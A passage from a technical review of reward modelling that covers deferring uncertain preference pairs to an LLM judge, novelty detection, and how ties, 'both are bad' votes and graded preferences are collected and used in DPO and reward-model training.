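Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tested deferral by model uncertainty alone. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 6,766 labelled pairs. It reads both answers together and predicts the reward gap directly, which avoids the problem of arbitrary constants. Its uncertainty score is

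u = √(1 + λ φᵀ Σ φ),

where φ lists the features that the network computes for a pair and λ is a scaling factor. Σ is the inverse of a small starting matrix plus the sum of p(1 − p)φφᵀ over the training pairs. That sum is the Fisher information from the theory of comparisons, so u is close to 1 for a pair that resembles many training pairs and higher for an unfamiliar one. APPO uses a similar quantity to decide which queries to withhold during training.

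The model also divides its predicted gap by u. A raw gap of 2 normally means an 88% chance, but with u = 1.4 it means 81%. Adding the uncertainty estimate reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The researchers sent pairs with u above a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. For comparison, they sent it the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

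| Test | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
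| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain quarter of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 produced two thirds of the improvement from sending them all. Using both models sometimes scored higher than using either alone. On ordinary chat, the reward model scored 95.8% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.5%, but sending 42.5% of all RewardBench pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised the chat score to 98.3%.

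Uncertain pairs also took the judge longer. When 24.1% of RewardBench pairs were sent to the judge, the test took 540 seconds if they were the uncertain pairs and 361 if they were random. Comparing by number of calls therefore overstates the advantage of sending uncertain pairs. On RM-Bench, sending 26.7% of pairs gave a lead of 3.1 points over random selection for the same number of calls, but interpolating between the random results suggests a lead of about 2 points for the same time.

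These experiments show that u is much better than chance at finding mistakes, but not that it is better than deferring pairs with predictions near 50%, because u was compared only with random selection. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty should also help most with real near-ties, and both tests probably contain fewer of these than ordinary preference data because one answer in each pair is labeled correct.

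### The effect on later training

Xu and colleagues then used the combined system to train a language model on about 20,000 prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and the system compared every pair. When DeepSeek-R1 judged a pair, the system replaced the reward model's predicted gap with a large gap in favour of the winner, or with zero for a tie. The table gives win rates on two benchmarks that use AI judges. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length.

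| Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| 6.6%, uncertain | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| 6.4%, random | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| 9.0%, uncertain | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| 9.3%, random | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| 18.3%, uncertain | 29.8% | 26.5% |
| 17.5%, random | 28.5% | 26.0% |

Sending uncertain pairs to the judge beat sending random ones in every comparison here, but by only 0.5 to 2.4 points. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, most results with uncertain pairs were about the same as with no judge. Sending 6.4% of pairs at random lowered the Arena-Hard score by 1.6 points, although the judge is more accurate than the reward model. Variation between training runs may therefore be as large as most of these gains. The evidence that deferral improves accuracy is much stronger than the evidence that it improves the quality of the trained model.

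### Can confidence detect unfamiliar pairs?

The most serious objection to deferral is that it may fail on unfamiliar inputs, where it matters most. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish between ambiguity rejection, for inputs whose answer is hard to determine, and novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. They explain that a model trained only to relate inputs to answers doesn't learn which inputs are common, so its predicted probabilities can't reveal novelty. Ordinary reward models are trained this way, so Chow's rule has the same weakness as ADPO. It accepts any pair with a large predicted gap, however unfamiliar the pair is.

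*SCOPE* (2026) sets the threshold for an AI judge so that its error rate on accepted pairs stays below a chosen limit, even with a finite calibration set. This guarantee requires new pairs to be exchangeable with the calibration pairs, meaning roughly that they come from the same source. Training a policy breaks this condition because it changes the answers the reward model judges, so the guarantee no longer applies. Ferrara and colleagues address only ambiguity and leave novelty to future work.

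The uncertainty score used by Xu and colleagues is a partial answer, since it depends on distance from the training data. It was higher on both benchmarks than on the training data, and accuracy fell as it rose. However, it was weakest on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. The reward model alone got 44.9% of these pairs right, which is worse than guessing, while DeepSeek-R1 got 78.9%. Sending 44.1% of all the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy on the hard part to 65.3%, which is 60% of the possible improvement. The same threshold achieved 94% of the possible improvement on the easy part. A likely reason is that a polished wrong answer can resemble the training data, and a reward model that has learned to favour polish will still misjudge it.

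A separate novelty detector can help with unfamiliar topics. Hendrickx and colleagues describe detectors that learn what training inputs look like and filter out anything too different before it reaches the main model. Neither a detector nor an ensemble will reliably catch a bias that runs through all the training labels. To catch that, a project needs people to check a random sample of confident verdicts, the same safeguard as for withheld queries. Its test set also has to include unfamiliar pairs, or the risk–coverage curve will overstate how well the system performs in use.

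### Turning deferred pairs into training data

Each deferral produces a label that could also improve the reward model. In the training run with the lowest threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judged 21,363 pairs, more than three times as many as the reward model had been trained on. Xu and colleagues used these judgments only to train the language model. They suggest adding the judgments to the reward model's training data, or sending the most uncertain pairs to people, but didn't test either idea.

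Retraining would reduce later deferrals. In a simplified version of their score, with one feature of size 1, λ = 1, a starting matrix of 1 and answers that are close to even, the score for a new kind of pair starts at 1.41, drops to 1.29 after two labels and reaches 1.12 after 12. With a threshold of 1.30, the model would start judging such pairs after two labels, which may be too soon. The project should therefore recheck the threshold on fresh pairs after each round of retraining.

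Deferred pairs also over-represent examples unlike the old model's training data, so the project should mix them with the original data and keep them out of the test set. If another AI model labels them, the reward model will also learn that model's biases.

Human labels would avoid that problem but cost far more. At Lambert's estimate of $1 or more per comparison, 21,363 answers would cost at least $21,000, and pausing a training run to collect them would be difficult. Developers could instead leave deferred pairs out of the current update, have people label some of them afterwards and use those labels for the next version of the reward model. If the annotators abstain too, those pairs will add no preference labels, and the next version will probably defer similar pairs again.

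## How people use ties and unsure answers

Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick no winner in more than a third of votes. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots and presses one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed almost 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% of them and "both are bad" another 17.0%.

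Paid annotators often get different options. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected about 40,000 pairs for which annotators could call either response slightly better, better or much better, or say that neither was valid, but could not rate them equal. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs that *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines, includes ties as well as slight and significant preferences.

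The wording of the question affects how often people use the tie button. In Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, professional annotators compared AI-generated videos and answered "A wins", "ties" or "B wins" separately for visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt. The paper's accuracy figures imply the tie rates in its test set of 26,500 pairs. The test uses a separate margin for each reward model and counts smaller score differences as ties. When ties are common, a useless model is most accurate if every pair counts as a tie, and its accuracy then equals the tie rate. Random guessing and three older reward models all scored about 59% on motion quality and 47% on visual quality, so those are probably the tie rates. For overall quality, random guesses were right on 50.3% of pairs without ties and 41.9% of all pairs, which implies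 only about 17% ties.

AI annotators choose ties much less often than people do. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged single-turn conversations from Chatbot Arena and called only 4.25% of them ties, a figure that includes cases where both answers were poor. A project that replaces people with an AI judge may therefore unintentionally lose most of its ties.

### How far annotators agree

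Published agreement figures often cover only the data left after filtering. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair, kept the three answers closest to one another, and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points on the scale. The remaining answers had a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a κ of 0.706 for helpfulness ratings after quality control. *Diverging Preferences* derived preferences from the same dataset's ratings, with three to five annotators per pair, and got 0.389. In MultiPref, annotators preferred opposite responses in about 39% of pairs after the researchers set aside pairs on which everyone had answered "tie" or expressed only a slight preference.

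After filtering, Wang and colleagues average the three remaining answers and round to the nearest whole number. A pair can therefore end up as "equal" because one person slightly preferred A and another slightly preferred B, even though nobody said the responses were equal. The researchers release the tied pairs but don't train reward models on them.

They also remove a pair if even one annotator says that neither response is valid. If each of five annotators has an independent 3% chance of saying so, the pair has a 14% chance of being removed.

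### What a non-choice can mean

Suppose someone asks whether they can eat rice that sat out overnight, and wants a source. Response A says no in one line. Response B also says no, and explains over four paragraphs that reheating doesn't destroy the toxin. Annotators could decline to choose because both responses give the same answer, because one is shorter but the other explains more, or because neither gives a source.

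| Annotator's reason | What the project should do |
|---|---|
| Both give the right advice, equally well | Train on the pair as a tie |
| I don't know whether reheating destroys the toxin | Ask someone who knows, and record no preference until then |
| I had no time to read Response B | Show the pair again and allow more time |
| A is quicker to use, but B explains more | Ask about brevity and detail separately, or state in the guidelines which matters more |
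| Neither gives a source, so both fail | Record two failures and ask which is less bad |

If the menu has only a "tie" button, all five annotators may press it. Training would then pull the two scores together in every case, even though only the first annotator clearly said the responses were equally good.

A vote of "both are bad" suggests that both rewards are below an acceptable level, which an ordinary comparison can't show. In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's model, a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below the voter's threshold. A reward model could learn that threshold, which would help a system decide when to show no answer.

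The threshold for calling both answers bad changes over time, however. Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed pairs of chatbots whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. Individual voters also became harsher, by about 1.9 points a month. But in 2024, people who picked a winner chose the stronger chatbot as often at the end of the period as at the start. A "both are bad" label from 2023 therefore doesn't mean the same as one from 2024, though a preference for one answer seems to keep its meaning.

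A project that collects labels over many months could correct for this by including some fixed pairs throughout. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested a similar correction by subtracting the monthly change measured on other chatbots' pairs. The average trend fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

Ties on Chatbot Arena seem to depend more on the question than on the chatbots. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of votes from the site, of which 30–40% were draws. This matches the combined share of "tie" and "both are bad" above, so the draws probably include both. Draws were 37% more likely than average on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Chatbots with similar ratings drew hardly more often than others. Not updating the ratings after a draw improved predictions of later votes by a relative 0.5–3.0% on average, depending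 on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

Reward models should take ties into account. When two chatbots both answer "Paris", the tie reveals little about their ratings because they may still differ greatly in ability. But a reward model scores the answers, and those are equally good.

### What happened when researchers trained on ties

Chen and colleagues built the Rao–Kupper and Davidson tie models, discussed earlier, into DPO. They note that developers commonly discard close pairs. Llama 3's developers, for instance, kept only pairs in which annotators had rated one response better or significantly better.

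The researchers identified ties using automatic scores rather than human judgments. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst translations formed a pair with a clear winner, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English, and about 800 of each for French to English. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers first trained a model on the whole dataset, then treated the pair with the smallest implied reward gap for each post as a tie. These ties made up about 15% of the pairs.

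Adding tied pairs to plain DPO lowered the quality of translations and summaries at almost every level of drift from the starting model. Using either tie model gave about the same quality as plain DPO without ties, with less drift. The next table shows how well each version separated clear pairs from tied ones on new translations when the Rao–Kupper formula was used to classify them. The last column gives the standard deviation of the implied reward gap on tied pairs, which should be small.

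| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Spread of gaps on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| Plain DPO, all pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| DPO with Rao–Kupper, all pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

When trained without ties, the model strongly preferred one translation over another even when the two were almost equally good. Training with ties and a suitable loss mostly fixed this. The Davidson version did about as well under its own formula, classifying 73.8% of all pairs correctly.

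This experiment is limited evidence about collecting ties from people, for two reasons. First, plain DPO needs a winner, so for tied pairs the researchers chose the translation with the slightly higher BLEURT score. The experiment compares a tie model with dropping ties and with forced choices, but not with half weights. Second, the tied pairs doubled the size of the translation datasets without raising the best quality. If each tie had cost as much to label as a clear preference, the project would have paid twice as much for labels to get a model that was about as good but had drifted less.

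### Later results with reward models

Liu and colleagues trained two video reward models on 182,000 pairs labelled by people, including real ties. The settings were the same, but one model used the plain Bradley–Terry loss and the other used the Rao–Kupper formula. The plain model often predicted large reward gaps between videos that annotators had called equal. With the Rao–Kupper formula, the gaps for these pairs clustered near zero, while those for clear preferences stayed large. They set the threshold parameter θ to 5, which gives two equally good videos a 67% chance of a tie. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a method for fast video generation, uses the same loss, also with θ set to 5.

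This loss pulls tied scores together and pushes clearly ranked scores apart more strongly than half weights do. If the reward model predicts a gap of 4 for a tied pair, half weights pull the scores together with a force (the slope of the loss) of 0.48, and the Rao–Kupper loss with a force of 0.91. For a clear preference with a predicted gap of 1, the plain loss pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.27, and the Rao–Kupper loss with a force of 0.65, because the Rao–Kupper model still predicts many ties at that gap.

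Giving each side of a tie half the weight can also help. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark single videos as "pass" or "fail", then built pairs from these labels. A pass beats a fail, and two passes form a tie. They then used the reward models to train a video generator.

| Reward model | Accuracy | VBench2 score after training | Motion-quality score after training |
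|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training (original generator) | – | 0.843 | −0.10 |
| Without ties | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| With ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |

The ties hardly changed the reward model's accuracy but roughly doubled the generator's improvement on VBench2, a benchmark of video quality. According to the paper, ordinary pairs don't limit how far apart the scores of two good videos can be. A few videos can therefore get extremely high rewards for an irrelevant feature, which the generator then learns to reproduce, and ties reduce these extreme rewards. The paper gives one result per method and no variation between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

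Lian and colleagues deliberately don't treat two failures as a tie, since one video may be much more deformed than the other. As in the rice example, saying that both are bad doesn't mean they are equally bad. Their ties are also weaker evidence of equality than a direct comparison, since Liu and colleagues found that annotators could still see subtle differences between videos they had scored identically.

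These studies support keeping real ties but don't show how best to use them. Half weights and a tie formula each beat dropping ties on some measure, but in different experiments with different kinds of ties, and neither experiment compared the two methods. Half weights are simpler and need no threshold.

### Using "slightly better"

Graded answers let people express doubt without abstaining. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the loss weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 with any number from 0 to 1, and report higher rewards on simulated robot tasks. However, a program gave the scores, and it oddly based them on how good the winning clip was rather than on the difference between the two clips. If two clips are at 95% and 94% of the normal reward range, the better one gets a weight of 0.975, which means an almost certain win.

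*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that, with human answers, giving stronger preferences more weight in the loss worked better than the plain Bradley–Terry loss. Kaufmann and colleagues found no significant benefit from using the preference strength that annotators stated. The results may differ partly because "slightly" means different things to different groups. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators from one company judged responses to general, science and coding prompts, and their answers clustered around "better" for one side or the other. Annotators from another company judged responses to multilingual prompts, and their answers clustered around the middle of the scale.

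Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may train annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The coding prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones and still produced the two clusters, which suggests that the difference comes from the companies. But an earlier English dataset with prompts from that source had a single cluster in the middle, so the evidence is mixed. A project with several groups of annotators should at least compare strength within each group before pooling the answers.

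### Does the option change how people answer?

To find out, researchers would have to give the option to a randomly chosen group of annotators, withhold it from the rest, and have both groups judge the same pairs. None of the datasets above was collected this way. Bıyık and colleagues compared learning with and without an "about equal" answer, but their users were simulated and didn't get tired or bored.

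Chatbot Arena's public voting log comes close to an unplanned before-and-after test of the "both are bad" button, because the site added the button on 29 April 2023, five days after the log begins. But the log has at most about 4,100 votes from before May, and both the chatbots and the visitors were changing quickly. So it can't show whether people who now press that button would otherwise have chosen a winner, pressed "tie" or left.

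A proper experiment would also need a suitable measure of agreement, because adding an "equal" button changes how often annotators agree even if they perceive the answers exactly as before. Suppose two answers have a reward gap of 1 under the Rao–Kupper model, with the threshold δ set to 1. Two annotators who must choose a winner agree 61% of the time. If both may answer "equal", they give the same answer only 41% of the time, but when both pick a winner, they agree 69% of the time. The option therefore appears to lower agreement when all answers are counted, and to raise it when "equal" answers are excluded. The better test is to train a reward model on each group's answers, collected with the same amount of annotator time, and compare the two models on the same new pairs.

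Lian and colleagues' comparison of formats has a similar difficulty. Their five annotators agreed on 77% of pass/fail judgements but only 55% of comparisons. Part of that gap could come from the number of possible answers. Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance, was still higher for pass/fail (0.49 against 0.35), so the pass/fail format probably made the task easier. But in the study of Chinese paintings, experts agreed more on comparisons than on five-point ratings. Annotators have less room to apply their own scales when they answer a yes-or-no question about a visible defect than when they give a mark out of five.

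It is also unclear whether paid annotators overuse ties to save effort. Frequent ties don't prove that they do, since Chatbot Arena's voters are unpaid and still decline to pick a winner 36% of the time. Those voters may also become more demanding with practice. Within the same month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad".

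Obvious pairs are a better test. Under the same Rao–Kupper model, a careful annotator answers "equal" on 4% of pairs with a gap of 4, whereas someone who presses the button to save time would use it about as often on these pairs as on near-ties. If a project hides 50 obvious pairs among the ordinary ones, the careful annotator should call about two of them equal, while someone who skips 30% of everything would call about 15 equal. A project can also make skipping less attractive, as Wang and colleagues did by requiring a short written reason for every answer, including "neither response is valid", so that declining to choose didn't save the annotator any writing.

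Projects could learn more from people who answer "equal" or "cannot say" by then asking which response they would pick if they had to. If these picks match other annotators' choices no more often than chance, forcing a choice adds only noise. If they match 65% of the time, the annotators knew more than their first answers showed, and the project has a record of both answers.
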